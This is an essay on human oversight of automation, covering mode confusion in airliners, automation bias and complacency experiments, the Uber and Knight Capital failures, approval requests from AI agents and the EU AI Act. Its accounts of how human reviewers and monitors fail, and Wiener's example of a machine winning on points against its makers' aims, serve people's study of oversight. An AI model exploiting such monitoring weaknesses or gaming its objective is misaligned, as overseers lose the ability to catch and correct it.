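At five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal approach path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change mode, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has selected. They had already selected 3,000 feet, which was above the aircraft's current altitude, so the autopilot began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. The NTSB explains that this put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed.

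He pitched the nose down and continued the approach, expecting the autothrottle to control the speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. The speed fell from the intended 137 knots to little more than 100, and the crew did not try to climb away until they were less than 100 feet up.

The crew had nearly cleared the fault without knowing it was there. The airline's procedure called for them to turn off both flight directors, which draw guidance bars on the pilots' displays, at the same time. According to *Asiana 214*, in the trade magazine AIN, this would have reset the autothrottle so it could control the speed again, but the crew did not have both off at the same time.

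The NTSB, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent and failure to monitor the airspeed. The contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. Pilots of the 777 already called this sequence the "FLCH trap", after the label on the button. AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) argues that the crew should have seen the speed falling regardless of the trap. That criticism is fair because the airspeed indicator was working, but a pilot who believes that a machine is holding the speed has less reason to check it.

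### Finding the disagreement with two state diagrams

If pilots know a trap well enough to name it, a designer might have found it on paper. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a way to search for such traps. The analyst draws two state diagrams, one of the machine and one of the operator's understanding of it. Each shows the machine's possible states and the events that move it from one to another. A computer then feeds the same events to both diagrams, in every possible order, and looks for a reachable state in which they disagree.

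Rushby's example comes from a simulator study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions. A captain in an MD-88 had to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. Setting 5,000 in a window armed the "altitude capture", which stops the climb at that height. As the aircraft approached it, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode, which also disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the wheel that sets the climb rate. A moment earlier this would only have changed how fast they got to 5,000 feet, but now it cancelled the levelling-off, and with the capture disarmed, nothing would stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as they went through it, though the capture had armed and then disarmed.

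A reduced version of Rushby's model needs four states for the machine and three for the pilot's understanding of it. In a "free climb" the aircraft climbs with no limit, and in a "limited climb" it will stop at the set altitude.

| Event | Machine | Pilot's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms the capture | Free climb → limited climb | Free climb → limited climb |
| Aircraft nears the set altitude | Limited climb → levelling off | No change |
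| Pilot turns the climb-rate wheel | Levelling off → free climb; otherwise no change | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the set altitude | Levelling off → holding; free climb continues | Limited climb → holding |

The table leaves out what the pilot does after the aircraft has levelled off. The two diagrams agree as long as both predict a stop at the set altitude or neither does. The pilot's picture has no levelling-off state, but this omission does no harm by itself, because an aircraft that is levelling off will also stop. Written as (machine, picture), the search runs as follows:

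1. Start at (free climb, free climb). The diagrams agree.
2. The pilot arms the capture: (limited climb, limited climb). They agree.
3. The aircraft nears the altitude: (levelling off, limited climb). They still agree, since both predict a stop.
4. If the aircraft now reaches the altitude, the result is (holding, holding), and all is well.
5. If the pilot turns the wheel first, the result is (free climb, limited climb). The machine will climb indefinitely, and the pilot expects it to stop.

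Rushby's program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a computer of the time. The program was at least as useful for checking repairs. Two other researchers had proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby added that change to his model, the program found a new disagreement: a pilot who pressed "altitude hold" on the way up would disarm the capture without expecting to. He corrected this, and the program found another, in which a second press of the capture button during levelling-off disarmed the capture but did not stop the aircraft levelling off. After one more change, the program explored all seven remaining states and found no disagreement.

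Nobody can observe a pilot's process model directly, so Rushby used a plausible one of the kind an analyst might take from a training manual. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann also compared a model of the machine with a model of its user, and asked whether the display gives the user enough information. If two states look the same on the display but respond differently to the same button, a pilot who relies on the display can't predict what the button will do. Rushby cites their analysis of an autopilot, then in service, that had this kind of flaw.

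The MD-88's display did distinguish the two states, by removing the word ALT from a small window. But the word disappeared only a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel, and even in McRuer and Krendel's simple tracking tests the shortest response delay was 0.14 seconds. Rushby's model does not represent time. When he gave its pilot a poor memory and an indicator light to read before each action, the repaired design passed, but only because reading the light took no time.

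The method scales to much larger systems than this one. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) found 52 transitions in a driving system's specification that broke at least one rule for keeping the driver informed. Someone still has to find out how many of the 52 would mislead a real driver. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu) similarly describes such proofs as applying to a suitably scaled model of the system. The analyst must also be able to list the machine's states. With a group of AI agents writing code, the analyst can realistically do this for permissions and approvals, but hardly for everything the agents might do in between.

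### Automation that hides a growing fault

The pilots of China Airlines Flight 006 knew which mode their autopilot was in but did not realize how much it was correcting to keep the wings level. On 19 February 1985, their Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when the outer engine on the right wing lost thrust. The left engines now pushed the nose to the right, which tended to lower the right wing. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot did not operate the rudder and instead held the wings level with the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that control roll.

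As the crew tried to restart the engine, the aircraft slowed. Control surfaces have less effect at lower speeds, so the autopilot turned the wheel further and further left until it reached its limit. The right wing then began to drop. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed, and by the time he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft had rolled more than 60 degrees. It dived about 30,000 feet before he regained control, and everyone survived. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V* lists peak loads of 4.8 and 5.1 g during the descent.

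The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) attributes the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and lists over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also concludes that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Two years before the accident, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had written that automatic control can camouflage a failure in this way.

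David Woods and Matthieu Branlat later gave the general pattern a name borrowed from medicine, decompensation. In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (2011), they describe a system that compensates for a growing disturbance until it has no capacity left, and then collapses quickly. A simple model shows why the collapse looks sudden. Let *d* be the size of the disturbance, *u* the correction that the automation applies and *u*max the largest correction it can apply. The operator sees only what the automation fails to correct:

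visible error = d − u = 0, as long as d ≤ umax

visible error = d − umax, once d > umax

If the automation can correct up to 10 units of disturbance and the disturbance grows by one unit a minute, the visible error stays at zero for 10 minutes. The instruments look the same at minute nine as at minute one, but the remaining margin, *u*max − *d*, has fallen from nine units to one. An operator who switches the automation off at minute nine to take a closer look has to handle all nine units of disturbance at once.

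The situation on Flight 006 was worse than this model describes, because *u*max shrank as the aircraft slowed. Throughout, the autopilot was visibly holding the control wheel well over to the left. The wheel's position shows how much the automation is correcting, but pilots in cruise mostly watch the result of the correction.

This is a failure of requisite variety as well as of attention. Together, the captain and the autopilot had a response that would have kept the wings level, because the captain could use the rudder, which the autopilot could not. But the captain had to know early enough that the autopilot was running out of ways to respond.

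### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, the automation created the disturbance. Boeing fitted larger engines than on earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose more likely to rise at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack became too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

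Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with that sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee described the sequence in its 2019 final report. MCAS put the nose down, and the captain raised it again with the trim switches on his control wheel, which interrupted MCAS. Five seconds after he released the switches, MCAS started again, using data from the same faulty sensor. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

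The flight manuals did not describe MCAS, so the crew's mental model of the aircraft did not include what was happening. The cockpit did not display the angle of attack, and the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display. The false reading also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings differ, but the one fact that would have explained the nose movements was the angle-of-attack reading that MCAS was using.

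A crew could stop MCAS without understanding it. The day before the crash, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and completed their flight. After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration reminded all crews of that procedure.

On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Better information had improved the crew's process model, and they switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail with the hand wheel. They appear from the flight data to have switched the electric trim back on. MCAS then lowered the nose once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

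In 1994, the crew of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya faced similar opposition from the autopilot, which trimmed the nose up while they pushed it down by hand. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) recalls the accident in an article on mode confusion. The difference is that the Nagoya crew had accidentally selected the mode themselves and could have deselected it.

Before regulators let the 737 MAX fly again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to stay off if they disagree. It now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never too strongly for the pilots to overcome with the control column. These changes are more dependable than a new warning or a longer manual because they stop MCAS from repeatedly opposing the pilots, whether or not the crew works out what is happening.

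### How well the remedies work

Airliners already display their active modes, usually in a strip at the top of each pilot's main screen. But when Björklund and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes, they found that pilots pay the strip very little attention unless they expect a change, and pilots usually don't expect uncommanded changes. Mumaw (2000), presenting a study of how pilots monitor a Boeing 747-400's automation, noted that they had no clear guidance on how to do it. Engineers at MIT tried showing a side view of the aircraft's vertical path instead of labels. When they tested it on airline pilots in a simulator, it made a statistically significant difference in certain types of scenario.

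After Asiana 214, the NTSB (2014) recommended a low-airspeed warning suited to the phase of flight. Such a warning would help a crew that had misread the modes, because low airspeed triggers it regardless of what they believe about the autothrottle. It has to come while the aircraft is still high enough for the crew to recover.

Pilots already limit the number of modes they use. When Sarter and Woods asked for a quick course change soon after takeoff, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used the simpler control panel instead of typing into the flight computer. Designers could remove some modes altogether, but each one they remove may be the best response to some situation. No airline flies two fleets that differ only in their number of modes, so the effect on accidents is unknown. A smaller change would be to keep the modes and remove only the transitions that a state-diagram search has shown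 to be misleading.

The obvious remedy for masked faults is automation that signals when it nears its limits. In the model above, an alert at half the maximum correction would come five minutes before any visible error. The case for such alerts rests on how masking works rather than on a count of accidents avoided. Autopilots also make large corrections in turbulence, so crews would soon learn to ignore an alert that went off every time. The alert should instead respond to corrections that persist or keep growing, and it should come early enough for the operator to find out what the automation has been correcting before it disengages. The crew of Air France Flight 447 did not have that time in 2009, when false speed readings made their autopilot disconnect over the Atlantic at night.

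## Why people supervise reliable machines badly

An early warning helps only if someone is paying attention to the machine, and people pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails. Bainbridge (1983) explained this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and cockpits. The chief irony she described is that a more advanced control system can depend more heavily on its human operator, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

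### How the operator ends up with an impossible job

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to remove the operator. But designers make mistakes too, and she considered these a major source of trouble in running a plant. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate, leaving the operator with what may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought about supporting.

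Typically the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so taking over demands more skill than normal running, but the operator now gets little practice. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

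Bainbridge doubted that people could watch a reliable machine effectively. She relied on an experiment by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who asked people to watch a pointer step round a blank clock face and report the occasional double step. They caught fewer as the watch went on. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her conclusion is somewhat stronger than Mackworth's result, since his participants got worse at noticing double steps but didn't stop noticing them.

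If people can't watch for rare faults, an automatic alarm has to do it. Someone must then notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not check it well after a long period without trouble. Some managers make operators keep a log of readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". A computer that follows fully specified rules can decide faster than a person and take more into account, so the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator's judgement is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting what it does.

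This step is weaker than the others because it is often easier to judge a result than to produce one. A pilot who cannot calculate the most efficient descent can still see that the aircraft is 30 knots too slow. The argument is more convincing when a bad decision looks just like a good one until much later, as with a diagnosis or a loan.

Bainbridge also thought the job was bad for the people who did it, because it was very boring and carried a lot of responsibility. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual.

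### Failures that nobody notices

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) described their results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any malfunction the system missed.

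For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. Some of them had automation that was constantly poor, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. People may also have less reason to keep checking a machine when its reliability doesn't change.

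When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people can't watch for rare faults. In these sessions, people monitored poorly when they had other tasks, because they gave their attention to the work that visibly needed it.

Doing a task by hand also helps people notice when it goes wrong. Strauch's 2017 tribute to Bainbridge, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system manually detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. Bainbridge had cautioned that although manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, they may miss changes in other variables as easily as someone monitoring an automatic controller would.

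### Wrong advice that people follow

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking the evidence oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known test of it in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, they had to press the right button in response to 100 events.

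Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and said the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
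| Followed, of the six wrong instructions | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3 per cent for those without it, and followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall. With the aid, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid would therefore do more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary one. That could easily be true in a cockpit, where a mistake made when the aid fails may kill people.

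The students expected the aid to miss some events. On average, they estimated that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. But students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to miss more events.

Professional pilots made a similar mistake in a simulator. Aviation Today (2000) describes trials in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine on the message alone, but they later said on a questionnaire that the message was not enough and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

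Skitka then tried some obvious remedies on another 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. Pairs made as many errors as individuals, but the second student in each pair had multiplication problems to do, which makes this result less discouraging. Putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Only explaining the two kinds of error helped. It cut the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 of six, under the normal training, to 2.59. It did not reduce missed events, probably because students had no instruction to prompt them to check.

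### Taking over from the machine

Even an operator who notices a failure may be slow to deal with it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, because the operator has stopped taking part in the control loop. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people navigate with the help of an expert system (a program that gives advice from stored rules), which later failed. The people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do next. How much they had lost track of the situation depended on how much control they had kept, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. For example, someone who only watches a program plan a route may never think about why it avoids a certain road, as they would if they planned the route themselves.

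*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a follow-up study of 30 people that separated the stages of a task. Automating the last stage, carrying out the chosen action, helped most while the automation worked. But when it failed, people who no longer acted themselves recovered less well.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. Handing more of the task to the machine improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened performance after a failure. The decline was most likely when the machine chose the action as well as analysing information. This suggests that a machine should sort and highlight the evidence and leave the choice to the person, even though routine performance would be somewhat worse. In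 the 1999 experiment, however, people understood the situation better when the computer chose among the options.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary. The NTSB found that the operator had repeatedly looked down at her phone during the trip and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact.

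The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had limited how its software could respond in an emergency. Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies. As in Bainbridge's account, the designers had left the operator the part of the job they could not yet trust the machine to do.

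The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of protection against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one a few months before the crash, and its managers rarely reviewed video recordings of operators at work.

The operator's assigned job resembled the condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues' participants did well, because monitoring was nearly her only task. But their sessions lasted 30 minutes, and nobody had a phone to look at. A bored person can find a competing task even when the employer assigns none. A second operator might have prevented the crash, though the results from Skitka's pairs give reason to doubt it. One crash isn't enough to show how often safety drivers stop watching.

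### When a better machine makes the checker matter less

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, and a person reviews each one. If *N* is the number of decisions, *p* the machine's error rate and *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, then

errors that remain = N × p × (1 − c)

At first the machine makes 50 errors, and the reviewer catches half. The machine then improves and makes 5, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, catches a tenth. In the last column, the improved machine is given unfamiliar cases and makes 50 errors again before the reviewer has adjusted.

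| | First machine | Improved machine | Improved machine, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Share caught | one half | one tenth | one tenth |
| Errors caught | 25 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Errors that remain | 25 | 4.5 | 45 |

The improvement cuts the remaining errors by more than four-fifths, but the reviewer now catches only one error in every 20,000 decisions. At 200 decisions a day, that would be about one every 100 working days. Removing the reviewer would have doubled the errors with the first machine, but with the second it would raise them only from 4.5 to 5 per 10,000 decisions.

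As the last column shows, this reviewer leaves 45 errors on a bad day, nearly twice as many as when the machine was worse. This is dangerous because organisations usually keep a reviewer to guard against bad days. Ordinary results don't reveal the problem, because they have been improving all along.

These numbers are invented, and no experiment shows that a tenfold improvement must reduce the catch rate from a half to a tenth. The example also overstates the benefit of review, because it assumes that the reviewer never overrules a correct decision. With the improved machine, one wrong correction in 10,000 decisions would do more harm than the review prevents.

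### Whether it makes sense to check less

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers had accused people of complacency without first working out how often those people should check their displays. Someone with several displays can't watch them all at once, and even the best schedule for checking them will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency.

A rough calculation shows the force of this. A check is worth making if

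p × c × L > k

where *L* is the loss from an error and *k* is the cost of the check, both in minutes of work. Say that a check takes one minute, an error costs 500 minutes to put right, and a check catches half the errors. With the first machine, *p* is 0.005, and a check saves 1.25 minutes on average. With the improved machine it saves 0.125 minutes, so it costs eight times what it is worth. Even a perfect check would save only a quarter of a minute. A sensible reviewer would stop checking every decision.

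Moray and Inagaki's objection makes a weaker defence of Skitka's students, because the students estimated that the aid missed nearly one event in five, and they could check it by glancing at another part of the same screen. But glancing took attention from the tracking task, and Skitka did not calculate how many glances would have been best, so the objection still partly applies.

It is weaker outside the laboratory, because the reviewer must estimate *p* from the past, and someone who rarely checks will be slow to discover that *p* has risen. Also, the effort of checking and the harm from errors often fall on different people. A clerk with a long queue saves a minute by approving a decision unread, while the applicant bears the loss if it is wrong. Skipping the check may then be sensible for the clerk but bad for everyone else. The employer has to allow more time for each decision, make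 errors easier to see, or stop relying on the check, because telling the clerk to be more vigilant will not change these incentives.

### Remedies, and whether they make things worse

Bainbridge suggested several remedies and found problems with most of them. Rare events that require a quick response need alarms, if necessary "alarms on alarms", but a mass of flashing red lights will confuse people. A display can show the correct value beside the actual one, but operators won't watch it if the computer almost never fails. The computer could use methods and work at a speed that the operator can follow when it makes decisions, but this may not be the most efficient way to run the process. If operators do check everything, they can lose the benefit of the machine. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also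 had to check the computer.

Her firmest advice was to avoid depending on a person to step in quickly. If a process is simple and cheap to stop, it should stop automatically. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. This advice would have ruled out Uber's arrangement in Tempe, where a person with almost nothing to do was the last safeguard against a collision that could happen within seconds.

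Bainbridge had already warned that extra computer failures would destroy the operator's trust, which is a reason not to vary the machine's reliability, even though Parasuraman and colleagues' results might suggest doing so. A better model is airport security, where scanners sometimes insert the image of a weapon into a picture of an ordinary bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Such tests make targets less rare without making the machine worse. They also provide a way to measure *c*, which is otherwise hard to know because nobody counts the errors that everyone missed. However, people may learn to recognise the tests, and the tests can only represent errors that someone has thought of.

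Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue more generally in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that the field's remedies (training, procedures, design and automation) can worsen the problems they are meant to solve, because they treat people as unreliable components whose variability has to be reduced. But designers can't foresee all the conditions of real work, and systems function mostly because people adapt to what the designers missed. In one study, anaesthetic teams had to set up a new monitoring display by hand before every heart operation to make it usable, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. A rule against changing the display would have prevented the adaptation that made it usable.

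Skitka's results partly support them. The instruction to verify and the on-screen prompt both depend on people following a rule as a machine would, and neither worked. But training that explained the errors did help, so the standard remedies don't always fail. Variability also has drawbacks, since the safety driver in Tempe departed from her instructions too. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend asking workers what gets in their way, including "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do". This could reveal that reviewers have too little time or can't see the evidence, but test cases are more useful for finding errors that reviewers have never noticed.

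### Language models and requests for approval

Most of this research used simple aids that announced an event or recommended an action. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies because earlier reviews had focused on traditional decision aids. A language model, which generates text in response to a request, can also produce fluent reasons for a wrong answer, so the operator has to check an argument as well as a recommendation.

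Trained professionals are vulnerable to this too. In a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. One group received advice with deliberate errors in some cases, and its diagnoses were less accurate than those of the group whose advice had none. Unlike Skitka's participants, the doctors had no infallible gauge to consult, only their own knowledge. Some of them may have weighed the evidence and still been persuaded by the wrong advice, and reminding them to check the evidence would not prevent that.

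AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and running programs, often ask for permission before they act. Anthropic has reported that users approve the great majority of requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. The users could be careless, or they could be careful and the agent could be asking mostly for reasonable things. If 98 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 98 and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100, so their approval rates are nearly the same. A better measure is how many harmful requests people refuse, which researchers can find by inserting such requests in a safe test environment.

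Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation would place an agent that acts only if a person approves at level five. That level accurately describes who has the authority, but not whether the person reads the requests. An operator who approves everything has in practice moved the agent close to the top of the scale. Operators would probably pay more attention if the agent sent fewer requests and kept them for actions that are hard to undo, but the designer would then have to decide in advance which actions are harmless.

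### Human oversight as a legal requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

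The experiments support some of these requirements better than others. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions when they were aware of automation bias, but they were no better at noticing what the aid had missed. The operator in Tempe already had a brake pedal, so a stop button would not have helped. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, the article also requires two people to verify a match separately. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, but they shared one screen and one set of controls, so the result is weak evidence about two people who check independently.

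*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance in tasks that involved a decision and improved it in tasks that involved creating something. It also reduced performance when the AI was better than the person, and improved it when the AI was not. Losses can arise when a reviewer wrongly overrules a good machine.

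A person working with an AI can fall further behind the AI alone even as their joint results improve. Suppose a person alone gets 70 cases in 100 right, an AI alone gets 90, and the two together get 85. If a better AI gets 96 and the pair now gets 90, the gap has grown from five cases to six, but the pair gets five more cases right. Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes therefore does not follow from Vaccaro and colleagues' finding, though the finding is a reason to ask what the person contributes.

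Accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. A person can also hear an appeal, take responsibility or notice that the system is solving the wrong problem, and an average score across test cases captures little of this. But a person who has neither the time nor the evidence to disagree can't do these things either. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for claims that a "human in the loop" makes a system safe when nobody has shown what that person does. They point out that "human in the loop" comes from robotics, where the operator gets information back from the machine and can correct it. Someone who reviews loan decisions may not get that feedback, because they may never learn which approved loans went wrong.

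Adding a nominal reviewer can leave people with less legal protection than full automation would. Wilson and colleagues note that some rights under the EU's data protection law, such as the right to an explanation, apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organisation that has a person approve every decision may therefore not have to honour those rights, even if that person almost never changes a result. Regulators could guard against this by asking what share of errors the reviewer catches in test cases and how many correct decisions the reviewer overturns.

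## Machines that outpace the people responsible for them

A reviewer who catches every error can still be too late to prevent the harm. Wiener warned of this in 1960, when one of the most impressive learning machines was a program that played draughts. He thought a machine's makers could lose control of it simply because it was faster than they were, even if it was no more intelligent.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

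In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common claim that people can always step in and change a machine's course because nothing comes out of it that they have not put in. He granted that people could probably understand any machine they built, sooner or later, but they might do so long after it had finished its task, when criticism could no longer change anything. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall and brakes may hit it before the brakes take effect.

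An off switch does not solve this problem, because the operator may learn too late that he should use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are strong enough to hold him up but who falls because his body does not tell him that he is tipping over. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen whenever the owner's loop delay is long compared with the time the damage takes to build up, even if the machines are not very fast.

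Wiener also expected bad results wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" are coupled for a common purpose but don't fully communicate what it is. A person who gives a colleague vague instructions can clear up misunderstandings as the work goes on, but instructions to a machine that is too fast to interrupt have to be right at the start. Wiener's example was a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

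Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in comments he drafted much later, Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

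Samuel was right that his draughts program, one of Wiener's examples, had not escaped his control. Wiener thought it had escaped Samuel's fully effective control because it could beat him after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. But Samuel wanted a program that played well. Losing to it meant he had achieved his goal, so he was still in control by the definition that Chin and colleagues use.

Samuel's reply does not address Wiener's argument about time. Even if everything a program does follows from rules its programmer wrote, the programmer may need a week to work out what the program does in a second. Wiener's argument does not require the machine to have a will. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness", which is close to Samuel's complaint that people blamed the computer for human failings.

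Wiener's argument applies only to actions that are fast and irrevocable, and people can undo many of the things that fast machines do. Financial markets have since provided evidence on both points.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital started using new software to send customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in its 2013 order against the firm. A technician had not copied the new software to one of eight servers. That server still had an old function, which was switched on by a marker that the new software reused. The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that detected when the customer's order was complete, so the function kept sending smaller orders.

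In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Samuel's description of machines fits this case, since the server followed instructions that Knight's own programmers had written, but that did not help Knight. Like Wiener's patient, Knight's staff had the strength to act but did not know what position they were in. They could have shut the system down, but they did not know what was wrong. Before the market opened, the system had sent them 97 emails that mentioned the problem, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and the old function then started on those servers too.

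### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report that September. It begins with an investment fund that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

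The rule makes sense if high volume means many people want to buy. That afternoon, high-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster, although there were few real buyers. It finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of that size, in which the fund used some manual trading and considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

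This was a small version of Wiener's war game. The fund presumably wanted to sell without disturbing the market, but it told the program to keep its sales to a share of the trading volume. How much this sale contributed is still disputed. High-speed traders were already active in an unsettled market, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader who had been placing large orders he intended to cancel.

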